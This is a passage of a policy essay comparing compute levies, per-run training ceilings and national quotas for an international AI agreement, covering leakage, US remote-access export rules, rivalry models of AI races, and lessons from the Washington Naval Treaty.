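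The EU charge is too new for good data on its effects, but models suggest that border charges only partly solve the problem. In Chen and colleagues' review, border charges reduced leakage by about eight percentage points. Fan, Mei and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism and Trade Policy* that the EU charge alone would reduce world emissions only modestly, because lower European demand makes fuel cheaper for everyone else. A border charge on AI would have the same weakness, because non-parties could still buy the chips that parties no longer wanted.

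### Controlling chips and rented compute

The few countries that make advanced chips can decide who gets them, so an export ban could help limit the movement of compute outside the agreement. Carbon agreements lack this remedy because many countries produce coal and oil. Parties that tracked chips for verification could use the same records to enforce the ban.

The United States already restricts chip exports, but its aim is to stay ahead of China, and it changes the rules often. In January 2026, its export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, stopped presuming that it would refuse licences to export certain chips to China and began reviewing applications case by case (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). An agreement could not rely on controls that one government can loosen whenever its priorities change.

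On 16 November 2026, the agency released a much stricter rule on remote access. BIS (2026) describes its purpose as stopping companies from getting around existing restrictions by renting chips in third countries. The rule took effect three days later, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports. It tries to close three routes to advanced compute:

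- **Renting:** Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if they know that it provides more than a certain amount of compute to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The limit corresponds to about 758 H100s.
- **Diversion:** Exporters need a licence to send these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, with an exception for companies based in the United States.
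- **Foreign manufacture:** Factories outside China face tighter limits on making advanced chips that Chinese companies have designed.

Chip sellers must find out who their customers' customers are and who owns them. If a data centre refuses to share this information, the seller must presume it serves restricted companies unless it can show otherwise. The rule can also apply to chips already abroad. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a data centre needs permission if it later starts providing the restricted access. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that the rule also covers compute used to train models for restricted companies.

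This is the kind of rule that an AI agreement would need against non-parties, but several gaps remain:

- A company that rented 750 H100s for 100 days could still perform about 6.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is more than DeepSeek-R1 took and over six times the ceiling in Scher and colleagues' draft.
- The rule does not cover chips in data centres inside the United States.
- Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that it removes an export control on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The government had never enforced that control, but removing it leaves one of the main channels of leakage open.

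The rule may also face legal challenges. The agency used to advise that renting out compute was not an export, and it had asked Congress for new powers over remote access. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) suggests that the agency is claiming broader authority than it had before.

The agency has also warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The threat resembles Nordhaus's tariff, except that the United States alone decides what other countries must do. A common agreement would let them help write the rules, which might make them more willing to cooperate.

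### Taxing AI where people use it

Parties could remove the tax incentive to relocate by charging the levy where customers live. The token tax that Irwin and colleagues propose works this way. A company that moved its servers to a non-party would still owe tax on every sale to customers in party countries.

Such a levy does little to limit training, however. A 10% token tax would match the $490 million levy on a run the size of Grok 4's only if sales in the parties reached $4.9 billion. The tax would also miss models that a company uses only internally or sells only to non-parties. Irwin and colleagues list models that users run on their own computers as another unsolved problem. Cloud companies in non-parties might also refuse to report how much their customers use.

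The market-access charge suggested earlier, based on training compute, would target the right activity, but foreign developers would have to let inspectors check their training runs. If a developer refused, the parties could assume it had used a large amount of compute, or ban its model. This would give developers that want to sell in the parties' markets a reason to cooperate, but not state laboratories that have no customers there.

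### A tax to keep compute at home

On 20 November 2026, President Trump threatened American technology companies with "a tremendous tax" if they build data centres in other countries. The Straits Times' *Trump says he plans to penalise US tech companies* reports that he gave no details and had not yet told his officials about the plan. According to Information Age, he said China would otherwise take all the data centres, and he objected to a $15 billion Google investment in Finland.

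This tax would apply only to compute outside the United States. A company could avoid it by building the same data centre in the United States, so total compute might not fall. The tax would also treat Finland like any other foreign country, even if Finland had joined a common agreement.

The same tax could reduce leakage if the United States adopted a common levy and taxed only data centres in non-parties. But it would also have to cover rented data centres, and Trump did not say whether his tax would. An Australian industry group told Information Age that companies which rent space to others own 87% of Australia's data-centre capacity.

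### Which form leaks less if the parties control chips?

If the parties included the countries that make advanced chips and the machines that produce them, and stopped selling both to non-parties, companies could no longer build large new data centres outside the agreement. Chips that the parties did not want would also not become cheaper for non-parties. But developers could still rent chips that non-parties already owned, and models could still spread.

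Those existing chips would be a serious problem at first. A non-party with only 1% of the 20.2 million advanced chips in Epoch AI's data would have about 200,000. If they were as fast as H100s, they could perform 1.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, more than any of the proposed ceilings allows. The parties would have to persuade such a state to join or accept inspections, perhaps by offering it new chips, or else wait for its existing chips to wear out.

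A levy on large training runs would probably push a little less compute abroad than a cap set at the same level, because developers could pay instead of leaving. But under either rule, a developer that wanted to leave would have trouble finding a large enough cluster of chips abroad. A levy on all compute would push more abroad than either, because many small users could each rent a few chips in a country outside the agreement without attracting attention.

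Leakage is therefore a good argument for a levy over a ceiling only while countries outside the agreement can freely buy chips. Chip controls, like verification, work better with a high ceiling than a low one. A smuggler could move the 116 H100s needed for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in a single truck, but a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take 100 times as many.

Export controls also give non-parties a reason to develop their own chips. If China stayed out, the controls might only delay its progress, because it already has a chip industry to build on. Control over chips would be much more secure if both China and the United States were parties.

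## Does a levy restrain states that compete for security?

A common levy could restrain two rival states as much as a common cap, because neither falls behind if both slow down equally. Rivalry makes secret cheating more tempting under either rule, but cheating on a levy is harder to notice. A government that fears falling behind can also fund AI development with public money. A levy therefore works best where private companies buy most of the compute with their own money, as they do in the United States.

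### Gains that depend on being ahead

Positional stakes are gains that depend on being ahead of a rival, not on one's own absolute level. Robert Frank (2005), in *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses*, uses houses and vacations as examples. Most people would rather live in a 3,000-square-foot house among 2,000-square-foot houses than in a 4,000-square-foot house among 6,000-square-foot ones. But most would rather have four weeks of vacation while others have six than two weeks while others have one. Because people care more about their relative position in housing than in vacation time, they spend too much on houses and take too little time off.

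Frank compares this to an arms race. A country that consumes less than its rival may be unhappy about it, but a country with weaker armed forces could lose its independence. Both countries therefore buy more weapons, which leaves them poorer and no more secure.

Rivals can all gain by limiting such a contest together. Taipei Times (2005) describes Thomas Schelling's example of hockey players, who may feel compelled to play without helmets if no rule requires them to wear one. Taking off a helmet gives one player a slight edge, but if everybody does it, the edge disappears and all the players are in more danger. A helmet rule is a quantity limit, while Frank defends taxes on positional spending. Either can work inside a country, where a government can enforce it on all the competitors, but rival states have no government above them.

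### What American and Chinese leaders say about falling behind

American leaders describe AI as a contest. In September 2026, a day after the head of Anthropic called for slower development, President Trump said he wanted to stay ahead of China "because whoever wins AI wins", according to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson accepted the need for some guardrails but said that losing the American edge "would be a national security threat". In November, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. He has warned that such rules could hold the country back in its race with China, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (2026).

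Chinese leaders also talk about winning. Liang's *Xi calls for innovation system overhaul to beat China’s global tech rivals* (2026) reports that President Xi urged scientists in July to "seize historical opportunities". 聯合新聞網's *「人工智能」主題 兩次進入中共中央政治局的集體學習議程* (2026) reports that he said in the same speech that the rise of AI both spurs people on and puts them under pressure. It also quotes a 2018 speech in which he called faster AI development an important means of winning the initiative in global technology competition.

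Xi emphasizes cooperation more when he addresses foreign audiences. Nine days after the July speech, he told a conference in Shanghai that AI must stay under human control and that countries should oppose putting one country's security above that of others (ECNS's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026)). He also said that AI development should not be "a solo performance by a single country" (The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026)).

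Each side suspects that limits would help the other. Jake Sullivan, national security advisor under President Biden, told the Los Angeles Times in May 2026 that Chinese officials naturally see American proposals for limits as a trap. At talks in Switzerland in 2024, they dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls.

The two governments have agreed only on narrower points. In late 2024, they agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. In November 2026, the US Treasury Secretary said Trump and Xi had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but VOA notes that no written statement includes this.

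### How rivalry leads to risk

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

A successful AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where e measures the enmity between the teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If e is 0, the teams don't mind who wins, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

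Suppose there are n teams and none of them knows how capable it or anyone else is. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster if it wins, which happens with probability 1/n. These effects balance at

s = μ / (en)

or at s = 1 if this would be more than 1. If μ is 1, two teams with full enmity choose a safety level of ½, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With half as much enmity the risk disappears, and with five teams at full enmity it rises to 80%.

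Information can make the race more dangerous. If the two teams with full enmity know their own capabilities, or both teams' capabilities, the risk rises from 50% to 67%. This could be a problem for an AI agreement, because rivals might learn from inspections how close they are. But the model lets teams cut safety in response to what they learn, which an enforced agreement would partly prevent. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) also cites a later model in which public information reduces risk, except when the race is highly rivalrous and cutting corners almost guarantees victory.

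*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022) models a race between two states that learn more about a dangerous technology over time. In each period, a state can use the most capable version it knows how to build, use a weaker version it understands better, or wait. A more capable version is more likely to win the race, but also more likely to cause a disaster for both states.

How a state behaves when it is behind depends on the enmity between it and its rival. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that a laggard does not use a risky version of the technology before it catches up if enmity is moderate or if it is not very capable. If enmity is high and the laggard is fairly close behind, it takes the risk in the hope of winning, and the danger falls if it catches up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a similar pattern from a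 laboratory experiment, in which participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. Participants also responded to what their opponent had just done.

China may be in the dangerous position of trailing the leader closely. According to VOA, former National Security Council official Chris McGuire said that the United States is ahead but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

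Under a levy, everyone uses less compute, but the developers with the most money usually still train the largest models. A strict per-run ceiling would instead let a laggard train models as large as the leader's. That could make a desperate laggard less dangerous, but it would take away part of the lead that American leaders say they want to keep.

### A model with two rival states

The ten-state model used earlier left out rivalry. Now suppose there are only two states, and each gains 1 from every unit of restraint by either of them. Restraint of q units costs a state ½q². It also loses v for every unit by which it restrains itself more than its rival, and gains v for every unit by which it restrains itself less. If the rival restrains itself by r units, the state's net gain is

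q + r − ½q² − v(q − r)

If both states accept the same limit, the last term is zero and each gains 2q − ½q². This is largest at q = 2, where each is 2 better off than with no restraint. The best common limit does not depend on v, so bitter enemies should want the same limit as states that don't care who is ahead.

Without an agreement, each state chooses q = 1 − v. If both have promised restraint of 2, a state that secretly breaks its promise also does best at 1 − v, and its gain from cheating is

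½(1 + v)²

The table shows how the incentives change as the lead becomes more valuable.

| Value of each unit of lead (v) | Restraint without an agreement | What each state gains from an agreement | Extra gain from secret cheating | Loss to the honest state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.125 | 1.125 | 2.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Rivalry increases the value of an agreement and the temptation to cheat by the same amount. The honest state loses twice what the cheater gains, which helps explain why rivals are reluctant to trust each other.

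Governments are equally tempted to cheat under a levy and a cap. Under a common levy of 2, companies restrain themselves by 2 units. A government with v = 1 would cheat by secretly refunding the whole levy or, under a cap, by letting its companies ignore the limit. Either way, restraint falls from 2 to 0 and the government gains 2.

The choice between the rules therefore depends on how likely a rival is to notice cheating. If a cheater loses 4 when caught, a 12.5% chance of detection is enough to deter cheating when v = 0, but the chance must be 50% when v = 1. Cheating is easier to detect under a cap, because a large forbidden run needs thousands of chips, while a subsidy can be hidden in a secret laboratory budget.

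Detection also has to be fast. Suppose the only punishment is that the honest state abandons the agreement once it notices the cheating. The cheater then gains ½(1 + v)² each year until discovery and loses the same amount each year afterwards. If the race has a 10% chance of ending each year, the cheater comes out ahead only if it stays hidden for more than about six and a half years. If the chance is 30%, that threshold falls to a little less than two years. These thresholds don't depend on v, but they depend on whether a state thinks it can win before its rival can respond.

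### Why a price may restrain rivals less than a cap

Governments that fear losing the AI race can fund AI companies themselves, which could cancel out a levy. Enikos' *Σι Τζινπίνγκ*, relaying New York Times reporting, cites an estimate that state-guided Chinese funds put more than $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. In 2025, the Chinese government and state banks promised hundreds of billions more. One technology park outside Beijing offers companies free computing power worth tens of millions of dollars.

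It is also hard to know what rate would restrain a government. In the two-state model, a levy of 2 is right for private companies whatever v is, as long as governments don't interfere. But suppose a government runs the laboratory itself and has to pay a charge of t for each missing unit of restraint, with the money going abroad. It will choose

q = 1 − v + t

The charge must therefore be 1 + v to produce restraint of 2. That is 1 for a government that doesn't care about the lead (v = 0) and 4 for one with v = 3. Negotiators can set a cap of 2 without knowing v.

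A single charge also restrains states unequally if they value the lead differently. Suppose one state values the lead at v = 1, the other at v = 2, and the charge is 2.5. The first restrains itself by 2.5 units and the second by 1.5, so the state that values the lead more gets ahead. A cap of 2 would keep them level.

Governments could also lie about v. A government that wanted a low charge could claim to care little about the lead. Outsiders already disagree about whether China has made such a claim sincerely. Chinese policy emphasizes practical uses of AI, while American companies aim for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do any intellectual task a human can. Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese leaders are "not as AGI-pilled" as Americans. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment reported that some people wonder whether this is "a fake out for an AGI program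 hidden in the mountains somewhere".

Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that the Chinese don't really expect superintelligence, because if they did, they would worry more that American models are one or two years ahead of theirs. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden, doubts that China has fallen behind by choice. Some heads of Chinese labs have complained about a lack of compute and said they may never catch up.

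A rival's tax rate is also less reassuring than a limit on what the rival can do. Military planners have to consider how a rival might behave in a crisis, and a government can suspend a tax overnight. A government with few advanced chips cannot acquire many nearly as fast. This favours a quota on chips. A per-run ceiling is less reassuring than a quota because it leaves the chips in place.

### Does more expensive compute make developers more careful?

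Even a levy that nobody cancels might not reduce risk. Jensen and colleagues model developers who buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. Performance is

p = B × Xₚ^β

and safety is

s = A × Xₛ^α × p^(−θ)

where Xₚ and Xₛ are the amounts of compute spent on each. A and B measure how productive a developer is, while α and β measure how strongly safety and performance respond to compute. The number θ measures how much harder it is to make a more capable system safe.

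A developer's chance of winning is its share of all developers' combined performance. The odds that a developer avoids causing a disaster are s to 1, so s = 4 means an 80% chance of avoiding one. In the main version, any developer can cause a disaster that harms all of them.

For identical developers, a higher price of compute makes a disaster less likely if and only if

θ > α / β

A higher price leads developers to buy less compute for both safety and performance. Buying less for safety makes a system more dangerous, but buying less for performance makes it easier to keep safe. If α and β are both 0.5, s starts at 4 and developers halve both purchases, the chance of avoiding a disaster rises from 80% to 85% when θ is 2 but falls to 77% when θ is 0.5.

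Nobody has measured θ for advanced AI. A levy helps if safety becomes much harder as systems grow more capable, and may do harm if cheap compute would have gone into making them safe. A national quota could have the same problem, because it also leaves less compute for safety work. A per-run ceiling would restrict safety research less, since developers could still carry out any number of smaller runs.

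When only one developer gets a discount, the effect depends on the size of the discount. If it is large enough, rivals cannot compete, and the favoured developer can concentrate on safety. But a small discount can increase the risk, because the developer that falls behind may cut safety to catch up. If only one state cancels a common levy, the effect is similar to giving that state's developers a discount. Unequal cheating could therefore make a race more dangerous even while total compute falls.

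Jensen and colleagues tested whether the pattern held by calculating the outcome for many combinations of values, but they did not prove it mathematically. Developers in their model cannot leave the race, so the model can't show what happens if a levy drives some of them out. The developers also pay for their own compute, unlike a state laboratory.

*Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a summary by one of the paper's authors, concludes that changing prices alone does not seem especially promising. Making the price depend on safety would probably be better, for example by discounting it for developers who pass an audit. Christoph's risk multipliers would do this, if evaluators could measure risk well enough.

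### Where a levy could still work

Private companies do most of the AI spending in the United States. Carnegie Endowment (2026) expects the largest American technology companies to spend about $670 billion on compute clusters this year. That money has to come from their profits, lenders and investors, so they have good reason to respond to a levy.

A levy reduces companies' compute use even if they compete for a prize that only one can win. Suppose two companies want a prize worth $80 billion, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of their combined compute. Each will spend $20 billion, because beyond that point another dollar of compute adds less than a dollar to its expected winnings. If a chip-hour costs $2, each buys 10 billion chip-hours. A levy of $1 raises the cost to $3, so each buys only 6.7 billion. Each still spends $20 billion and has the same chance of winning, but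 uses a third less compute.

Opponents of compute taxes also assume that companies respond to cost. Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* warns that one would harm American innovation and global competitiveness. A common levy would at least apply to foreign competitors too. It might restrain Chinese companies more than American ones, because Chinese companies have much less money. Sheehan compares OpenAI's valuation of nearly $800 billion with about $20 billion for leading publicly traded Chinese AI companies. But the heavier burden would also give the Chinese government more reason to help them pay.

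Pooling the revenue would make the levy a real loss even to a state that runs its own laboratory. If two rivals split the pool equally, half of every payment would go to the other side. That might be a strong deterrent, but few governments would agree to finance their main rival, so the money would be better spent on joint inspections.

Caps also have a weakness, because a state can obey one for years and then suddenly break it. A data centre with 100,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 12 days. If everyone else had stopped at a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, the new model would have 100 times as much training compute as any legal one. If a levy had instead slowed growth but left several developers training models of 10²⁶ FLOP, the same run would give the state no lead.

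A low ceiling thus makes breaking the rules more rewarding, especially for a state that highly values being ahead. Inspectors who constantly monitor the chips could raise the alarm as soon as the state expelled them, but its rivals might have less than two weeks to respond.

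## How could compute quotas be divided among unequal states?

No way of dividing compute quotas suits both the United States, which has most of the world's AI compute, and China, which has far less but is unlikely to accept a permanently smaller share. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 shows that rivals can agree on unequal quotas, but also that the weaker state may leave once it resents its smaller share. A per-run ceiling or a common levy would avoid the dispute over shares, although either would affect some states more than others.

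### How much compute does each state have?

The United States has received 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022, China about 10%, and all other countries about 18%, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. China's share includes the chips it makes itself. Epoch AI also estimates that by the end of 2025, smugglers had brought into China chips with the computing power of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be roughly a third of China's compute.

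Other estimates for China vary widely. In April 2026, *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the China and technology newsletter ChinaTalk, put the country's compute at the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. That is 14% of a world total of about 20 million, with a range of 9% to 24%. By October, the newsletter's *The Lithography Lever* gave around one million in China and almost another million rented abroad, against more than 30 million in the United States. In November, ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* said that China rents two-fifths of its compute, and about a week later its *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* said one-fifth. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its own Chinese figures as lower bounds because the country's computing infrastructure is opaque.

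If quotas were based on current use, China could claim 24% of the total and the United States could offer it 9%, both citing the same estimate. China would also have to admit to holding smuggled chips to claim a quota for them, and granting that quota would reward China for evading American export controls.

The parties would also have to decide whose quota covers rented chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that the location of an AI supercomputer does not necessarily determine who uses it. ChinaTalk reports that three sites in Johor, Malaysia, hold roughly 94% of the overseas compute that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. If quotas applied by location, those chips would count against Malaysia's quota, and China could get around its own quota by renting chips in countries that had not used all of theirs. If quotas applied by user, data centres would need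 customer checks like those the United States now requires for rented chips.

### Dividing a fixed total

Suppose the parties freeze the world's compute at its present level and call that 100 units. The table shows how five rules would divide this total, using Epoch AI's figures for shares of present use and rounded shares of world population and economic output.

| Rule | United States | China | Everyone else | Who gains most | Who would probably refuse |
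|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present use | 72 | 10 | 18 | The United States | China and other states that expect to grow |
| Economic output | 26 | 17 | 57 | Rich countries with few chips | The United States |
| Population | 4 | 17 | 79 | Populous countries with few chips, such as India | The United States |
| Equal shares for the two rivals | 41 | 41 | 18 | China | The United States |
| Halfway from present use to population | 38 | 13.5 | 48.5 | Populous countries with few chips | The United States |

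Every government can work out its share under any formula in minutes, so arguing over the formula is much the same as arguing over the shares. Of these rules, only present use would not require the United States to give up compute, but it would limit China to a seventh of the American amount. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario project, assumes that China's share will rise to around 15% by 2031, so a 10% quota would be a third less than China could expect without an agreement.

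The parties could divide quotas by economic output, which might seem a fair compromise because larger economies have more use for compute. Each state's share would then depend on how they measure output. At the market exchange rates used in the table, the American economy is about 50% larger than China's, but China's is larger after adjusting for its lower prices.

China would get 17 units whether quotas were divided by economic output or by population. If it cared only about its own compute, it would have no preference between the two. If it cared about its position relative to the United States, it would prefer population, because the United States would then get 4 units instead of the 26 it would get by economic output.

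Under a population rule, the United States would have to switch off about 28 million of its 30 million H100-equivalents or buy quotas for them from other countries. At $1 per chip-hour, the quotas would cost about $250 billion a year, nearly twice the $130 billion that Cooper thought Americans might pay for equal carbon rights.

A gradual move from present use to equal shares per person would delay this loss. Climate negotiators know the idea as "contraction and convergence". If u is a state's share of present use and p its share of population, its share after t years of a T-year transition is

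s = (1 − t/T) u + (t/T) p

Over ten years, the American share would fall by 6.8 percentage points a year. If the total could grow by 20% a year, the American quota would still rise for five years, to about 95 units, and would stay at or above its present 72 until the ninth year. A later government would therefore have to make the largest cuts, and it might leave the agreement, as Canada left the Kyoto Protocol.

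An auction would give quotas to the highest bidders, which would favour American companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle hold an estimated 71% of the world's AI compute, and Epoch AI finds that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. The Chinese government could bid on its companies' behalf, but it would often be paying for permission to use chips they already own. The parties could also find themselves arguing over formulas again when they divided the auction revenue.

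### The Washington Naval Treaty

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all planning expensive new battleships. When they met in Washington in November 1921, US Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes proposed that they build no capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) for ten years, scrap the ones under construction and fix their total tonnage at a ratio of 5:5:3. The treaty they signed in February 1922 allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons each and Japan 315,000. France and Italy got 175,000 tons each.

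The parties first disagreed about how strong each navy already was. The Japanese delegation put the existing strengths of Britain, the United States and Japan at 147, 100 and 70.5, according to the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online. Britain could have claimed some superiority on this basis, but accepted parity because it expected to come third if the naval race continued.

Japan's navy calculated that it needed at least 70% of the American fleet's strength to win a war in the western Pacific. American naval planners largely agreed, so their delegation insisted on 60%. The two sides were in effect bargaining over who would win a war, so no formula based on population or wealth could have settled the dispute.

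Japan accepted 60% largely because of its chief delegate, the navy minister Kato Tomosaburo, who overruled angry naval officers. He wanted good relations with the United States and thought the treaty would help Japan's public finances. He also obtained Article XIX, under which the three powers promised not to fortify their Pacific islands further. Without new bases near Japan, the United States would have found it harder to use its larger fleet there.

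Competition then moved to cruisers, which are smaller warships. Hughes had wanted to apply the same ratio to them, but Britain asked for 450,000 tons to protect its empire's sea routes and offered the United States only 300,000. The delegates gave up on national totals and agreed, with little debate, that no cruiser could exceed 10,000 tons. Navies then built cruisers right up to this limit. In the foreword to *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (Goldstein and Maurer, 1994), Ernest May cites Hedley Bull's argument that the limits on big-gun ships also stimulated work on aircraft carriers and submarines.

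The powers failed to agree on cruiser totals at Geneva in 1927 but succeeded in London in 1930, where Japan again received a lower limit than Britain and the United States. EBSCO's *London Naval Treaty* attributes Japan's later refusal to extend the treaties to resentment of its second-class status. Japan announced in 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty, whose limits expired at the end of 1936. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* argues that the treaty had brought Japan important strategic benefits, but that its naval leaders disagreed.

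The Washington Naval Treaty prevented a battleship race for over a decade, but Goldstein and Maurer argue that it also kept Britain and the United States from rearming quickly enough in the 1930s. States that keep to a compute quota could face the same problem if a rival prepared to leave the agreement.

### What carries over to compute

The treaty suggests that a weaker state may accept a smaller quota if it expects to fall further behind without one. Forecasts differ on whether China would fall further behind. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that this could fall to around 1% by 2028 without foreign memory chips. But ChinaTalk reports that China could approach or match American AI chipmaking within a decade if it keeps importing advanced chipmaking machines at its recent rate. Chinese leaders who believe the second forecast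 would have good reason to wait before accepting a smaller quota.

The gap between the rivals is also much larger now. Japan's naval officers objected to a quota of 60% of the American total, and quotas based on present compute use would give China only about 14%. If the two countries instead divided their combined 82 units at the naval ratio of 5:3, the United States would get 51 and China 31. The United States would have to give up 29% of its compute, and China could triple its own.

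If American export controls stayed in place, China would lack the chips to use much of such a quota, leaving it with a surplus like Russia's under Kyoto. China would therefore probably ask for chips as well as a quota. A promise to sell it some chips could make an unequal ratio easier to accept, as Article XIX did. Unlike a promise not to build bases, though, chip sales would directly strengthen America's rival.

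The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, considers the comparison with arms control a category error, because AI is a general-purpose technology and states compete over its industrial inputs. This is a strong objection to national quotas, since a limit on total compute also restricts hospitals and weather forecasters. It is a weaker objection to a per-run ceiling, which doesn't affect most ordinary uses.

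The negotiations over cruisers support Weitzman's view that states find it hard to bargain over separate quotas. They also show that a limit on size alone does not stop competition. Similarly, under a per-run ceiling, developers could do many runs just below the limit and compete on algorithms.

### Would trade in quotas help?

Among partners, trading quotas moves compute to the states that can use it best. If a unit of quota is worth 5 to Canada and 8 to Britain, both gain when Canada sells it to Britain for 6. Between rivals, a sale also shifts the gap in their quotas by two units, because the seller loses one and the buyer gains one.

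Let a and b be the ordinary value of a unit to the buyer and the seller, and let v be the value that each places on a unit of lead. The seller needs at least b + 2v for the seller, and the buyer will pay at most a + 2v for the buyer. A sale can therefore benefit both only if

a − b > 2(v of the seller − v of the buyer)

Suppose the United States is the seller, with b = 5, and China is the buyer, with a = 8. If both have v = 3, the United States will sell for 11 or more and China will pay up to 14, so they can trade. If China's v is 1 instead, it will pay at most 10, so they won't trade. Trade therefore tends to move quotas toward the state that cares more about being ahead, which could make a race more dangerous.

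This calculation assumes that a leading state would sell its lead at some price. A government that fears for its survival may refuse to sell at all, and the United States already turns down valuable sales to China for security reasons. ChinaTalk describes applications by ByteDance and Alibaba for 1.12 million H200 chips, the H100's successor, for data centres in Southeast Asia. At the price of an H100, the chips would have been worth about $35 billion, but the US export control agency returned the applications without acting on them. Oracle also cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to the Chinese company Tencent after American officials raised concerns. The Washington treaty went further and barred its parties from transferring warships to any foreign navy.

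Sales by other countries could still upset the balance. Under the population rule, those countries would have 79 units but currently use only 18. If the United States bought all 61 spare units, it would have 65 to China's 17. If China bought them, it would have 78 to America's 4. The parties could prevent this by limiting each rival's total after trades, or by letting states trade only within their own alliance. Either rule would keep some of the savings from trade, but the rivals would still have to negotiate how much each side gets.

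### One ceiling for everyone

A per-run ceiling avoids negotiations over shares, but it restricts the leading state first. Suppose the ceiling is 10²⁷ FLOP, the leader's largest run is the size of Grok 4's, and a follower's is a tenth as large. If both states' largest runs grow fivefold a year, the leader reaches the ceiling in about 5 months and the follower in about 22. The follower would therefore match the leader's run size about 17 months after the leader reached the ceiling.

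American opponents of limits object that other countries could use limits on American companies to catch up or move ahead. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* recommends talking to China but gives this warning, citing the Washington treaty as a caution. Scher and colleagues concede that their draft agreement would give up the American technological lead, but they consider a race to superintelligence more dangerous.

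The United States would still have some advantages, however. With 72% of the compute, its companies could carry out more runs and serve more customers than anyone else. A ceiling below today's largest models could also preserve more of its lead than a higher one. If people can keep using existing models, as Scher and colleagues propose, a country that is behind could not legally train a model as large as those the leader already has. Its best chance of catching up would be better algorithms, which their draft agreement also restricts.

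In a scenario by Scher and Thiergart, the United States has about 80% of the world's AI chips, and China threatens war unless American AI development slows down. The two reach an agreement under which inspectors monitor mostly the United States. Such a one-sided agreement makes sense only if the leading state gets something in return, which in this scenario is avoiding a war.

A single ceiling also leaves open who controls the agreement. Scher and colleagues propose an executive council that would start with the United States and China and might later add states with significant power or leverage over AI development. Other countries would have to accept a ceiling they had little part in setting.

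### What could states without frontier AI get?

States with few chips lose little under a high ceiling, but the parties need them to refuse to host forbidden projects. Scher and colleagues suggest offering them security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and imposing economic sanctions if that is not enough. The parties could also offer older AI models or a direct share of the economic gains, as Scher and Thiergart suggest for China in their scenario.

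Access to compute could be worth more than a share of the levy. If the United States set aside 1% of its 30 million H100-equivalents for other countries, they would get about 2.6 billion chip-hours a year, worth about $5.3 billion at a rent of $2 an hour. That is about twice the $2.7 billion a year that the levy might raise in the earlier example. If states shared all the levy revenue among people outside the United States and China, each person would get about 40 cents a year. But a provider can withdraw access during a dispute, so countries that rely on that access might want guarantees or some chips of their own.

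Spending permit revenue on local auditors and evaluation facilities, as Christoph suggests, makes better use of small sums than distributing them to a whole population. A few million dollars can train inspectors but would come to very little per person. It would also give countries without frontier AI some influence over how the agreement works, since they could check American and Chinese developers' claims themselves.

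States with leverage could probably demand larger quotas than states in need. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea control steps in chip production that an agreement would depend on, and Malaysia hosts data centres that Chinese companies want to use. A poor country with neither chips nor data centres would have much less to bargain with, even though a catastrophe could harm it as much as any other country.

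### How a levy would divide the burden

A common levy also divides compute among states, although they don't have to negotiate their shares. If it led all developers to use 10% less compute, the United States would give up 7.2 units, China 1 and everyone else 1.8. Their shares would remain 72%, 10% and 18%, as under the present-use rule.

Unlike that rule, the levy would let these shares change. A state whose developers grew faster than others could increase its share without asking for a larger quota. This would remove one of China's main objections to quotas based on present use, and the United States would keep its lead unless other countries outgrew it.

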